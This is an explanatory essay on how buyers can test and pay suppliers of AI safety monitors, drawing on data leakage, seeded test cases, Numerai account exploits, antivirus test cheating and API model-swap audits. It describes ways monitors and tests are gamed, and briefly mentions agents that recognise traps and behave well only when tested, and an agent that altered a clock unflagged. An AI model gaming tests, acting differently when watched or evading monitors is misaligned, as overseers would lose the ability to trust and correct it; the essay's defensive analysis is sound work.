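Even the best-known datasets contain near-copies of the same item in their training and test sets. Voxel51's *On Leaky Datasets and a Clever Horse* examined part of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using its official split into training and test images. Because of such leaks, about 10% of the test images inflated the model's score, which fell steadily as the company removed them. Voxel51 sells tools for this kind of work, so it has an interest in finding problems, but anyone can repeat the comparison.

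If the supplier's training data contained near-copies of 40 of the 400 harmful cases, a monitor with a true catch rate of 80% would probably catch all 40, and 288 of the other 360. Its score would be 328 instead of 320, which would earn the supplier an extra $2,000 a month. This overlap can easily happen by accident when a buyer gives its suppliers a practice set. If the buyer has 40 attacks in ten versions each and divides the transcripts at random, nearly every attack will have versions in both the practice set and the scoring set. The buyer should put all versions of an attack in the same set.

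Information recorded after the outcome can be harder to spot because it often looks like ordinary data. H2O.ai's guide *Target Leakage* describes a model that predicts sinus infections from whether a patient has taken antibiotics. Patients take the antibiotics after the infection, so they can't help a doctor predict it. Elder Research's *It is a Mistake to Accept Leaks from the Future* describes a project to find car club members who might buy insurance. One code appeared in about a quarter of the records, and everyone who had it had bought insurance. After a long inquiry, the analysts learned that the code recorded how a customer had cancelled the insurance, so only people who had already bought it could have one.

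Transcripts contain similar traces. If the buyer's old monitor ended harmful sessions early, many of the harmful transcripts will stop abruptly, and a new monitor can learn to flag short transcripts. A transcript may also include a refusal, a warning to the user or a reviewer's tag. The referee should cut each harmful transcript at the point where the monitor would have to classify it, and cut the harmless ones at similar points so that the endings don't reveal which transcripts are harmful.

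Replacing leaky data may not stop the leak if the organiser makes the new data the same way. In a Kaggle contest to predict cryptocurrency prices for the trading firm DRW, the host cancelled every submission and issued a new dataset, according to a contestant's forum post, *95% Accuracy notebooks in the recent DRW Crypto Market Prediction Kaggle Comptetition*. Two or three weeks later, one entry scored about 0.95 and 260 contestants were above 0.90. The contestant, a newcomer, guessed that people were again using information from the future.

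### The Deepfake Detection Challenge

The contest most like a test of safety monitors ran in 2019 and 2020. Facebook and several partners offered $1 million for software that could recognise deepfakes, which are videos altered with AI. Contestants trained their models on 115,000 videos and saw their scores on a public test on Kaggle. Facebook then ran the submitted programs on 10,000 videos that no contestant had seen.

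Meta AI's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020) reports that the best model on the public test was 82.56% accurate, while the best of the 2,114 participants reached only 65.18% on the hidden videos. With 10,000 videos, chance would explain a difference of about one percentage point. None of the top three on the public test finished in the top five on the hidden videos. The winner had been fourth on the public test, and the next four had been 37th, 6th, 10th and 17th.

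Contestants fitting their models to the public test explains at most part of the fall, because Facebook had deliberately made the hidden test harder. It added real videos from the internet, awkward cases such as make-up tutorials, and types of alteration that the public test did not contain. Only the proportions of real and fake videos stayed the same. Overfitting was also slight in most of the Kaggle contests that Roelofs and colleagues studied. The cause matters less to a buyer, because one that chose a supplier by the public ranking would have chosen the wrong one and got far worse results than it expected.

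Both detectors and deepfakes have improved since 2020. *IEEE Signal Processing Cup 2025*, the IEEE Signal Processing Society's announcement of a later contest, still calls the effectiveness of existing detectors questionable, especially against attacks absent from their training data.

The Deepfake Detection Challenge also produced a dispute over what data a contestant may use. A team called All Faces Are Real was in first place until Facebook and Kaggle disqualified its entry. According to Synced (2020), the team had trained its model partly on faces from YouTube videos with a licence explicitly allowing commercial use, and partly on a public collection of Flickr photographs. The team said Facebook believed that some of this data "clearly appears to infringe third party rights" but did not identify which data it meant. The team denied knowingly breaking any rule and asked why Kaggle had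 never explained that outside data also had to meet the stricter rules for documenting a winning entry. The team is seventh on Meta AI's final list.

According to Analytics India Magazine's *Online Backlash Starts Against Facebook & Kaggle After Disqualifying The Winners*, Facebook said contestants could use outside data only if it was available to everyone for free. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the team had found the test answers, so the dispute was about permission and fairness, and the hidden test could not have prevented it.

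A rule of equal access makes sense in a contest but would be a mistake in a monitoring contract, because the buyer wants its supplier to collect attacks that nobody else has. The contract should allow private training data, forbid the use of test cases, and require the supplier to record where its data came from and what rights it has to use it. The two companies should agree on these terms before the first test, when neither knows who would benefit from a strict reading.

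### Public safety tests in a monitor's training data

Basing payment on a public benchmark, a published set of labelled prompts that many developers use to compare their models, would save the cost of writing cases and let both sides check the result. But the supplier could download the answers and train on them, without needing to hide them in the code the way BestPetting did.

Test data can also leak into training without the supplier's knowledge. A supplier such as Apollo, whose monitor runs on other companies' language models, can't inspect everything those companies used for training. Copies of a benchmark may appear in research papers, code collections and discussions of particular prompts. A written promise not to train on the benchmark therefore covers only the training that the supplier controls.

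The buyer can look for contamination by comparing a monitor's score on the public prompts with its score on newly written ones. A lower score on the new prompts may only mean that they are harder, as the deepfake results show. For reference, the buyer can run both sets through a second monitor whose training finished before the benchmark came out. The following figures are invented and assume 400 harmful prompts in each set.

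| | Catch rate on public prompts | Catch rate on new prompts | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's monitor | 92% | 74% | 18 points |
| Reference monitor | 78% | 70% | 8 points |
| Difference | 14 points | 4 points | 10 points |

The reference monitor has had no exposure to either set, so its eight-point fall estimates how much harder the new prompts are. The supplier's monitor falls ten points more than that. With sets of this size, chance could account for a difference of up to about eight points, so the result is grounds for suspicion but weak evidence for withholding payment. The difference could also have an innocent cause, since the supplier may have studied the same well-known kinds of attack as the people who wrote the benchmark without using their prompts.

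The table also shows how much a leaked benchmark can make a buyer overpay. The supplier's monitor appears to catch 56 more of the 400 harmful prompts than the reference monitor on the public set, but it catches only 16 more on new prompts. At $250 per additional catch, a buyer relying on the public set would pay $14,000 for an improvement worth $4,000.

### Testing the test before launch

The referee can find many of these leaks before any supplier sees the scoring set. Elder Research advises analysts to look hardest at any input that works too well. The referee can do this systematically by training a very simple model on details that should not reveal whether a transcript is harmful:

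1. Collect the length, time, file size, identification number, position in the file and formatting of each transcript, but none of its words.
2. Train the simple model on half of the cases, 200 harmful and 50,000 harmless.
3. Use it to score the other half.
4. Calculate the area under the curve, and the catch rate at a false alarm rate of 0.1%.
5. If either result is clearly better than guessing, remove one detail at a time to find out which is responsible.

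With 200 harmful cases, random guessing will usually give an area under the ROC curve between 0.46 and 0.54. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, it would catch none of the 200 cases in most tests, and three or more in only about one test in a thousand.

The referee needs both measures because they detect different leaks. Suppose the buyer's staff wrote all the harmful cases during a 40-hour working week, while the harmless ones come from traffic spread evenly over all 168 hours. The simple model could then use the time of day and week to reach an area of about 0.88, but it could not pick out individual harmful cases at such a low false alarm rate. If instead 20 of the 200 harmful cases had a telltale file size, the simple model would catch all 20, but the area would be only about 0.55, barely outside the range of chance.

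A high score doesn't prove a leak. Harmful sessions may really be longer than harmless ones, in which case a monitor can fairly use length. The referee has to find out whether the clue would also exist in real traffic, usually by asking someone who knows how the buyer collected the cases.

A similar test can detect clues in the text. The referee removes the harmful request or action from each harmful transcript and a comparable passage from each harmless one, then trains a small language model to guess which transcripts were harmful. Some success is expected, because people who ask for dangerous help often lead up to it. But if the model does nearly as well as it did with those passages included, the remaining text reveals which transcripts are harmful.

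None of this would have exposed BestPetting, because the clue was in the team's program and the test files could have been clean. To detect that kind of cheating, the referee can reword every harmful case without changing its meaning and run the monitor again. A monitor that doesn't use stored answers will change its verdict on some cases, about as often in one direction as in the other. If it changes 20 verdicts, its total catches should usually change by no more than nine. A monitor with stored answers for 40 cases that it would otherwise miss would lose about 40 catches.

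Rewording leaked test cases is much less effective against a supplier that has trained its monitor on them, since a language model can often recognise the same attack in different words. To detect such training, the referee needs attacks written after the supplier finished its monitor.

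## New test cases, hidden test cases and delayed payment

The safest test starts after the supplier has delivered a sealed copy of its monitor, and uses only cases created after that date.

### Cases from after the deadline

The K Prize, a Kaggle contest for AI systems that fix real software problems, collects its test set after submissions close. Konwinski (2025), in *K Prize round one closed; what's next*, announced that 616 teams had entered the first round and that collection would now begin. The first winners were due three months later. According to Latif, in *AI Coding Contest's First Winner Scores Just 7.5%*, the winner received $50,000 for solving 7.5% of the problems. This 2025 result is no guide to current systems. It also doesn't prove that older tests had leaked, since the new problems may simply have been harder.

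A monitor's buyer could run the same kind of test like this:

1. On 1 March the supplier gives the referee a sealed copy of its monitor.
2. During March the referee takes 100,000 presumed harmless transcripts from new traffic and has people write 400 new attacks.
3. In April the referee runs the copy on all of them. People check the label of every attack and of every harmless transcript that the monitor flagged.
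4. At the end of April the buyer pays for March.

The attacks are the main expense. If each one costs $100 to write and check (an invented price), the 400 attacks in a test cost $40,000, or 40% of the monthly performance fund. Running the copy on 100,400 transcripts adds about a tenth of a month's computing, or roughly $2,000 for the better monitor. A supplier that improves its monitor on 10 March also has to wait until the next test for its score to reflect this.

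### Replacing the scoring set on a schedule

A buyer can cut the cost by using each attack for several months and replacing part of the scoring set every month. But a supplier that works out an answer from its first invoice can profit from that answer until the buyer retires the attack. The table is based on assumed pay of $250 per catch and a case that the monitor would otherwise miss.

| Months each attack stays in use | New attacks per month | Monthly cost | Most that one leaked answer can earn |
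|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | $40,000 | $0 |
| 4 | 100 | $10,000 | $750 |
| 12 | about 33 | $3,300 | $2,750 |

Four months is probably a reasonable compromise if the referee runs a sealed copy of the monitor. If the supplier hosts the monitor and can store the transcripts, the referee should use each attack only once. The referee should retire all versions of an attack together. The buyer can then recover some of the cost by giving them to its suppliers as training material.

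Replacing the set in stages also helps the referee detect leaks. If a monitor catches 80% of the newest attacks and 90% of those about to be replaced, the supplier may have learned the older ones. With 100 attacks in each group, chance could produce a gap of nearly ten percentage points. After four months of results, that figure falls to about five points.

### Why live traffic hides the misses

Real traffic is free and always new, but it is almost useless for finding misses. In the running example, the monitor leaves 998,920 transcripts unflagged each month, and about 20 of them are harmful. If reviewers read a random 10,000 of the unflagged transcripts each month, they will find 0.2 harmful ones on average, and none in 82% of months. At five minutes per transcript, this would take more than 800 hours a month.

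Even reading everything wouldn't be enough to tell whether the supplier had switched to its cheaper monitor, because the number of misses would vary by about nine either way from month to month and the cheaper monitor would add only five.

Reviewers would find more missed misbehavior by reading the unflagged transcripts with the highest suspicion scores. But the supplier's monitor assigns those scores, so this method overlooks the monitor's worst mistakes. METR's monitor gave a score of 0 to the transcript of the agent that altered the clock, so reviewers using this method would not have read it.

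### Putting known cases into real traffic

A seeded case solves this problem because the referee already knows the answer. The referee places a harmful transcript unannounced among real ones and records whether the monitor flags it. With 400 seeded cases a month, the buyer gets the same precision as from a separate scoring set while testing the monitor that is handling real traffic.

Companies that pay people to label data use the same method and call the cases gold or golden questions. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) model a company that pays each worker a base salary plus a bonus for passing a test on such questions. They conclude that the questions should have nearly certain answers and look like ordinary ones. In their model, the gap between the company's outcome and the one it could achieve by observing effort directly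 shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of golden questions. Going from 400 to 1,600 questions would cut the gap by about 55%.

Limiting tests to cases whose correct answers are certain avoids disputes over payment, but it excludes the ambiguous transcripts on which good and mediocre monitors differ most.

*The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites a rule of thumb that the number of test cases should be the square root of the number of labels a worker provides. For a million transcripts, that is 1,000 cases. If all of them were harmful, the margin of error on the catch rate would fall from four percentage points to about 2.5.

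Airports have the most experience with seeded cases. Their X-ray machines project stored images of bombs, guns and knives onto images of passengers' bags, and record whether the security officer notices. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million of these projections, shown to 728 officers at a European airport over four years. The machines added a threat image to 2.9% of bags.

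Buser and colleagues compared the results with about 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. An officer's odds of passing a covert test rose by nearly half for each standard deviation increase in their score on the projected images. But officers caught 79% of the smuggled items, a smaller share than they caught of the projected ones. If monitors behave similarly, seeded cases can show which supplier is better but overstate how much either one catches. A buyer should occasionally run its own covert tests, with people attacking the system through ordinary accounts.

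Buser and colleagues measured how reliably the scores ranked the officers. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. They recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, if a score has consequences for the person. Reaching 0.9 took an average of 481 images per officer in each half-year, but officers saw an average of 345.

An airport tells the officer immediately whether the threat was real, which helps with training and motivation. A monitor's buyer should instead report only a monthly total, because a reply on each case would give the supplier that case's label.

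The referee also needs a private list of the seeded cases so that nobody suspends an account or calls the police over an invented attack. Human reviewers can assess each case before learning that it was seeded. The 320 seeded cases that the monitor catches would increase the reviewers' reading by 30%, but they would also raise the share of flags that are for harmful transcripts from 80 of 1,080 to 400 of 1,400, which may help the reviewers stay alert.

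### Recognising a seeded case

If a supplier can tell which cases are seeded, it can run its better monitor on those and the cheaper one on everything else. It would be paid for an 80% catch rate while catching 75% of real harm.

Airport officers sometimes recognise projected threats because they look artificial. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta and colleagues (2022) had 51 officers rate 600 of the images. The officers found visible flaws or an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse, in 34% of them. They found problems in 65% of the images with a threat projected onto loose items in a tray, but in only 8% of those with a threat projected onto a bag. A referee who inserts a harmful step into a real transcript should likewise choose a session in which that step would make sense.

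Repeating a test case can reveal that it is a test, even if it is realistic. In *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, Checco, Bates and Demartini (2020) built a system that lets workers collectively identify the gold questions in a job. A browser plug-in turns each question into a short code, giving similar questions similar codes, and sends it to a shared server that counts how often each question appears. Because the company has only a small stock of gold questions, they come up more often than the others, and the plug-in warns workers to take care with them. Varying the wording doesn't reliably prevent this, because the codes still match.

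Those workers had to cooperate because each saw only part of the job. A supplier that hosts its own monitor sees all the traffic and can do the counting alone. It may also notice that the seeded cases come from new accounts or arrive at regular intervals. The referee should use each case once, send it through accounts with a normal history, and add harmless cases made the same way.

The monitored model may also recognise a test, depending on how the referee creates the case. If the referee inserts a finished transcript, the model has no chance to change its behaviour. If the referee sets a trap for a working agent, such as a password left where the agent will find it, an agent that recognises the trap will probably behave well, and the monitor will have nothing to catch. The remaining harmful cases would come from agents that didn't recognise the trap, and those cases may be unusually easy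 to catch. Finished transcripts are therefore a better basis for a supplier's pay, though traps are more useful for studying the agents.

### Numerai's delayed payments

Numerai, a hedge fund that manages about $700 million, has paid outsiders for stock-market predictions since at least 2016. Its current rules are one example of how to pay suppliers based on data that arrives after they submit their work.

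Under the rules in Numerai's *Staking*, participants can lock up some NMR, the company's digital currency, as a stake on each set of predictions. The fund trades on an average of all the predictions, weighted by stake, so predictions without a stake have no influence. For rounds since 6 November 2026, the formula is

gain or loss = stake × (8 × NCORR + 32 × NMMC),

with gains limited to 200% of the stake and losses to 100%. Numerai's *Scoring* defines NCORR as the correlation between the predictions and the outcome, and NMMC as what the predictions add to the combined forecast. Both scores first remove the influence of a set of standard factors. A participant with an NCORR of 0.01 and an NMMC of 0.005 would gain 8% + 16% = 24%.

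The final score covers 60 trading days and is available about 12 weeks after submission. The stake stays locked until then, so the first rounds under the new formula will not pay out until around the end of January 2027. A new round opens about every weekday and 64 are usually running at once, so a participant willing to risk a total of 64 NMR stakes 1 NMR on each. Numerai also scheduled a penalty that reduces gains for participants whose predictions change a lot between rounds, starting with the round of 14 November.

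Numerai destroys the NMR that participants lose, so it doesn't profit directly from their mistakes. If the buyer of a monitor kept forfeited deposits, it would gain by making the test harder. It could avoid this conflict of interest by agreeing in advance to give the money to charity.

Stock predictions are much easier to score than monitors because after 60 days Numerai knows the return on every stock, including those that a participant got wrong. The 20 harmful transcripts that a monitor misses may never be discovered, and a buyer can never be sure that it has found them all. The buyer also can't observe what a blocked agent would have done. Numerai gets its answers by waiting, but an equally long delay in a monitoring contract would help only if someone were labelling transcripts in the meantime.

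### One supplier under several names

Participants have repeatedly exploited Numerai's rules by using more than one account. In the forum thread *How was the tournament at the beginning of numerai?*, a participant recalls that in the early days, when nobody could lose a stake, some people ignored the limit of one account each and uploaded thousands of random predictions. Random predictions cost nothing to submit, and a few were bound to score well.

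Stakes made this more expensive, but a bonus for accounts near the top of the leaderboard created a new exploit. Numerai's forum post *Leaderboard Bonus Exploit Uncovered* explains that a participant could enter risky predictions from one account and their exact opposite from another, with equal stakes. The gains and losses on the stakes would cancel out, and the account that did well would collect the bonus.

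Numerai found a version of this with three accounts, called Madmin, Madmax and The_Guy. Each first staked 40 NMR in October 2019. Their scores added up to zero in every round, but no two accounts were exact opposites, so comparing them in pairs didn't expose the scheme. In less than six months their combined 120 NMR grew to 222, of which Madmin held 167.

Numerai first announced that it would cancel the gains and ban all three accounts. It then reversed this decision and let the accounts stay and keep the money, excluding them only from the bonus's last 100 days. It reasoned that the owner had not evened out the stakes over time, as someone avoiding all risk would have done, and that Numerai was responsible for designing rules people couldn't exploit.

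The new limits on gains and losses could bring back a small version of the problem. If one account scores +150% and its opposite scores −150%, the first gains 150% of its stake and the second loses only 100%. Scores within ±100% still cancel out, so the trick works only in extreme rounds. No public evidence has turned up that anyone has tried it.

A monitoring contract that pays a bonus for passing a threshold has a similar weakness. Suppose a buyer holds an open trial and pays $13,000 to any supplier whose monitor catches at least 311 of the 400 harmful cases. The cheaper monitor passes about 11% of the time. If its supplier enters ten variants under ten company names, and the variants' errors are independent, at least one will pass about 70% of the time. Variants of one product usually share most of their errors, but the supplier can make them differ on borderline cases, much as the three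 Numerai accounts did.

The buyer should find out who owns each company, and can also make false names unprofitable. If every entrant forfeits a $1,700 deposit when it fails, a supplier of the cheaper monitor loses money on average under each name. The deposit costs an honest supplier of the better monitor only about $200 per trial. Paying in proportion to catches, without a threshold, also removes most of the advantage of using false names, because more variable results no longer raise average pay.

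### Harder cases or a worse monitor

When the test cases keep changing, a lower score may mean that the monitor got worse or that the cases got harder. A rising score is ambiguous too. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, officers caught a growing share of the projected threats over the four years. The airport said only that it replaced at least 10% of the images each year, so the officers may have become more skilled or may have learned to recognize repeated images. The data could not separate the two explanations.

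A buyer can separate them with two extra measurements. The buyer runs a reference monitor, such as an open-weight model that it never updates, on every new set of cases. It also keeps an anchor set, a fixed group of harmful cases that the referee runs only on sealed copies and never uses for payment. The table uses invented catch rates for January and June.

| Supplier, new cases | Reference monitor, new cases | Supplier, anchor set | Most likely explanation |
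|---|---|---|---|
| 80% → 74% | 70% → 64% | 80% → 80% | The cases became harder |
| 80% → 74% | 70% → 70% | 80% → 74% | The monitor became worse |
| 80% → 74% | 70% → 70% | 80% → 80% | Attackers learned to avoid this monitor |
| 80% → 80% | 70% → 64% | 80% → 80% | The supplier kept up with harder cases |

The anchor set gives the more precise comparison because both versions of the monitor are tested on the same cases. If their results differ on 10% of 400 cases, the margin of error on the change is about three percentage points. Using the reference monitor to correct for the difficulty of new cases adds noise. If its results differ from those of the supplier's monitor on about a quarter of the new cases, the margin of error on the change between two months is about seven points, compared with 5.5 for the uncorrected scores. The referee should therefore average several months before adjusting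 pay.

Both tools also become outdated. An anchor set from January contains none of the attacks invented since, so a supplier could maintain its score on that set while falling behind on all other cases. A reference monitor that never changes will probably do worse each year, so a contract that based payment on the supplier's lead over it would reward a supplier whose own performance had not improved. The buyer should replace both about once a year and run the old and new versions side by side for a few months.

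In the airport study, the officers became harder to tell apart as average scores approached 90%, and Buser and colleagues advise replacing the easiest images when this happens. A buyer that follows this advice also has to raise the price per catch, or the supplier's income will fall because its monitor did well.

### Paying for agreement when nobody knows the answer

For some transcripts, even careful reviewers can't agree on a label. Peer prediction pays each participant according to how well its report helps predict the others' reports. This relies on honest reports being related because they all depend on the same facts.

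Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply this to language models. A separate model, the expert, estimates the probability of one participant's answer before and after seeing another's. The participant whose answer the expert saw receives

score = ln(probability after) − ln(probability before).

Suppose suppliers A and B each flag 20% of a group of ambiguous transcripts, and B flags 60% of those that A flags. When A flags a transcript, the expert raises its estimate that B will flag it from 20% to 60%. A then scores ln(0.6/0.2), or 1.10, if B flags it and ln(0.4/0.8), or −0.69, if B doesn't. A averages about 0.11 over all the transcripts if it reports honestly. A would average about −0.10 if it flagged 20% at random while the expert still trusted it.

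Qiu and colleagues tested peer prediction on models answering questions in 85 subjects. Asking a language model to judge the answers directly worked worse than guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the judge's size. Peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert. But it worked much better in mathematics and science than in the humanities, where its scores barely correlated with accuracy. Deciding whether an ambiguous request is harmful may be more like answering a humanities question than a mathematics or science one.

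Their proof that honesty is the best strategy assumes that everyone starts with the same beliefs about how answers are related. They extend it to people with different beliefs, but only for large groups. A buyer of monitors may have only three suppliers, but the formula requires more than 600 participants and as many experts when there are two possible answers, modest disagreement (their two measures of it add up to 1), a tolerance of 0.1 in the score and 95% confidence.

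Collusion is a more serious weakness. If A and B agree to flag the roughly half of transcripts that have an even number of words, each supplier's report predicts the other's perfectly. Once the expert has learned the pattern, each supplier earns an average of ln(1/0.5), or 0.69, which is more than six times what it would earn by reporting honestly. Suppliers can get a similar benefit without an agreement if they build on the same language model and make the same mistakes.

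Qiu and colleagues' main theorems don't cover collusion, and their experiments on it gave mixed results. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored better than honest ones when at least half the participants were deceptive. With a much smaller expert, honest answers mostly still scored better, but results were inconsistent when three of the four participants were deceptive.

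The alternative is to check a random sample of the transcripts and pay only for those. *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) measures how many such checks a peer-prediction scheme can replace, and the savings can be large when expert labels are expensive. But *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) finds that, for every general peer-prediction scheme it examines, combining the scheme with spot checks requires at least as many checks to make honesty the best choice as using spot checks alone.

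A buyer with 300 ambiguous transcripts a month could have a panel of experts settle 30 of them, chosen at random, and pay suppliers only for those 30, at ten times the usual rate. Suppliers would earn the same on average and would gain nothing by agreeing with each other. If the panel can't settle a transcript, the buyer is better off paying nothing for it than paying suppliers for agreeing with each other.

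## Checking that the tested monitor is the one in use

A buyer that keeps its scoring set fresh and secret can still pay for the wrong thing if the referee tests one monitor and the supplier runs another. Within about a week in spring 2015, antivirus testers caught two companies manipulating their tests.

### Qihoo 360 and the borrowed engine

The Chinese company Qihoo 360 gave away an antivirus product with four detection engines, including its own, QVM, and one from the Romanian company Bitdefender. On 30 April 2015 three testing laboratories, in Austria, Germany and Britain, published a joint statement, *AV-Comparatives, AV-TEST and Virus Bulletin comment on allegations of inappropriate behavior*. They found that every product Qihoo had submitted for testing had the Bitdefender engine on by default and QVM off. As far as the labs could determine, users in Qihoo's main markets received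 the product with QVM on and Bitdefender off. The labs said the settings users received gave them considerably less protection and probably more false alarms. Users could change the settings, but most people never do, so most tests use the defaults.

According to He Yini (2015), in *Qihoo 360 says to quit test amid AV-C's cheating accusations*, the labs began investigating after an article published in Chinese on 20 April accused Qihoo of cheating. They found the test configuration even in copies on apparently public pages of Qihoo's websites, so a tester who downloaded the product instead of accepting a copy could still have got the test configuration. When the labs asked for an explanation, Qihoo first admitted to smaller changes, such as switching on the detection of cracked software and directing the product's online lookups to servers near the labs. It confirmed that the engines differed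 too only after several more requests.

The labs withdrew every certification and ranking they had given Qihoo that year. Qihoo replied that it had "explicitly declared" the configuration when it submitted the product and that the labs had confirmed it. It said it left the Bitdefender engine off for the public because most of its users had slow computers, which was not a limitation in a lab. It also called the labs' standards outdated and withdrew from their tests, according to the South China Morning Post's *Qihoo cuts ties with three antivirus testing firms in software dispute*.

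It's unclear from the public accounts whether Qihoo declared the settings in advance. Even if it did, people who chose the product for its score got different settings from those tested. The choice of engine could make a large difference. AV-TEST's *Qihoo 360*, a list of the lab's results, shows that in October 2017 another Qihoo product scored 1 out of 6 for protection with its default engine and 4 with engines from Avira and Bitdefender. Both versions scored 5.5 for speed. The equal speed scores cast some doubt on Qihoo's explanation, although this was a later product and the lab's computers may have been faster than those of typical users.

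### Tencent and the list of file names

Qihoo had also accused two Chinese competitors, Baidu and Tencent, of submitting special versions. The labs found settings named after testing labs in all three companies' products, but no evidence that these gave Baidu or Tencent a significant advantage. AV-TEST then looked at its speed tests and found a different problem in Tencent's product.

AV-TEST measures how much an antivirus product slows down a set of ordinary programs. Its chief executive, Andreas Marx, told iTnews that Tencent's results had improved suspiciously from one month to the next (*Security vendor Tencent found cheating in tests*). Tencent's product contained a list naming exactly the programs in the test, such as AcroRd32.exe (Adobe's PDF reader), and did not scan anything on it. When AV-TEST renamed the programs, Tencent's speed results became significantly worse.

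The shortcut could also make users less safe, because a virus could avoid a scan by using one of the listed names. The labs said the shortcut brought ordinary users minimal benefit, in a statement reprinted in Cluley's *Another anti-virus vendor caught cheating in independent tests*. They withdrew Tencent's affected awards for 2015. Tencent said it had broken no rules and threatened to sue AV-TEST, according to frogboy's forum post *Cheating Chinese antivirus company Tencent to sue AV-Test.org*.

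Marx said Tencent kept extending the list to match the programs in the next test. In The Register's *Tencent stripped of antivirus rankings for cheating on tests*, John Hawes of Virus Bulletin suggested that the company learned about these programs through the product's many feedback systems, which sent it data from each user and made it very hard to keep anything secret. A lab that installed the product would have been one of those users. This explanation is plausible, but the published accounts include no record of what the product sent.

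A commenter on Cluley's article put much of the blame on the testers, who could have taken a few seconds to rename the files before every test.

### The same faults in a monitor

Qihoo's fault was submitting a special test version. Tencent did not do this. The labs found its shortcuts in all recent public versions, so Tencent would have passed a check that the tested copy matched the public one. But its product behaved differently when it detected a test, and its telemetry, the data that software sends back to its maker, apparently revealed what the test contained.

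How easily a monitor's supplier could do the same depends on who runs the monitor.

| Fault | Supplier hosts the monitor | Buyer runs the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Special test version | The supplier can change models at any time, even for a single request | The supplier has to deliver different files or settings, which the buyer can compare |
| Recognising the test | The supplier can send anything from the referee's account to a better model | The monitor can still react to peculiarities of the test cases |
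| Telemetry | The supplier's servers receive every test case | The supplier receives test cases only if the monitor can connect to the outside |

In the running example, a supplier that hosts its monitor could use the better version for the referee and the cheaper one for everyone else, saving nearly $10,000 a month. The buyer can check for this as AV-TEST did, by changing the label but not the task. It could send 400 retired attacks from the referee's account and reworded versions of them from ordinary accounts, as seeded cases. By the earlier estimate for reworded cases, an honest supplier's two totals should usually differ by no more than nine catches, while a supplier that switched monitors would catch about 20 fewer attacks from the ordinary accounts.

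### Detecting a swapped model from its answers

A supplier can also change a hosted classifier without intending to deceive anyone. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) shows that Perspective, a free online tool that rates how toxic a comment is, labelled some texts differently when researchers scored them again. A buyer that had set its blocking threshold using the old scores would have blocked different messages without changing anything itself.

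Most research on the problem concerns companies that sell access to other developers' language models. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the security of such services, cites a 2024 audit of nine companies in which 11 of 31 services gave answers that differed statistically from those of the published model. Such differences can have innocent causes, such as compressing the model to save memory. Unofficial resellers have a worse record. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11 of 24 services from three resellers failed a test of the model's identity. One Google model answered about 84% of a set of medical questions correctly through Google's own service but about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues point out that even a service that passes may change models later.

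Detecting a swap from text alone is difficult. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to distinguish a model's answers from those of a compressed copy, but the classifiers did no better than guessing. A statistical comparison of the answers worked for some larger models, but it failed when the provider used the compressed copy for only a fifth of requests. A provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send those to the genuine model.

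Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, do considerably better. Their method requires a copy of the model that the provider claims to use:

1. The auditor sends 200 ordinary prompts and collects the answers.
2. The auditor's copy of the model calculates how surprising each answer is, compared with what that model would normally write.
3. The auditor adjusts for settings that shift all the answers together, such as how much randomness the provider allows.
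4. The auditor counts the answers that are still very surprising, and suspects a swap if there are more than honest providers' settings would produce.

The method's false alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% on 26 apparently honest services. When a substitute model wrote 10% of the answers, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups, for less than 16 cents in access charges per audit. With the same number of requests and comparable calibration, two older methods, including one from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), never detected 10% substitution in the main tests.

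In one set-up, however, Mei and colleagues' method detected the substitute model at most 7% of the time, even when the substitute wrote a quarter of the answers. The substitute was the previous release of the same model, and a supplier's cheaper monitor may well be just as similar to its better one.

Cheaper methods can show that a model has changed, but not what replaced it. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) checked 189 services every hour for more than four months by asking for a single word and recording the probabilities the model gave to possible words. The estimated cost is 14 cents a year per service. The method in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) needs only the text of the answer. It uses prompts for which two words are almost equally likely to come next, so even a small change to the model can change the answer.

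A buyer could do the same with a few transcripts that score close to the monitor's threshold. This should reveal an accidental change, but a dishonest supplier could notice the repeated transcripts and save the old answers.

### Comparing live verdicts with a sealed copy

Monitors often return only a flag or a score, which gives the buyer much less to analyse than a paragraph of text. But if the referee holds a sealed copy of the tested monitor, it can run that copy on transcripts the live monitor has already processed and compare the outputs. The supplier can't prepare for this check, because the referee chooses the transcripts afterwards. The referee doesn't need to know which transcripts are harmful, since it only checks whether the two monitors' outputs match.

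Some disagreement between outputs is normal even when the model is the same. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one model received the same prompt 1,000 times, with randomness switched off, and produced 80 different answers. Tiny rounding differences, which depend partly on how many requests the computer is processing at once, can change a word and then everything after it. The method in *DiFR* reduces the problem by having both sides use the same random numbers. More than 98% of the tokens (words or parts of words) then match, and 300 tokens are enough to identify a heavily compressed model almost perfectly.

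Suppose the referee picks 200 live transcripts that its sealed copy scores near the threshold. Two runs of the same monitor disagree on 1% of these, and the better monitor and the cheaper one disagree on 10% (both figures are invented). An honest supplier would have about two disagreements with the sealed copy, and a supplier that had switched completely to the cheaper monitor would have about 20. If the referee investigates whenever it finds eight or more, it will wrongly suspect an honest supplier about once in 1,000 checks and miss a complete switch even less often.

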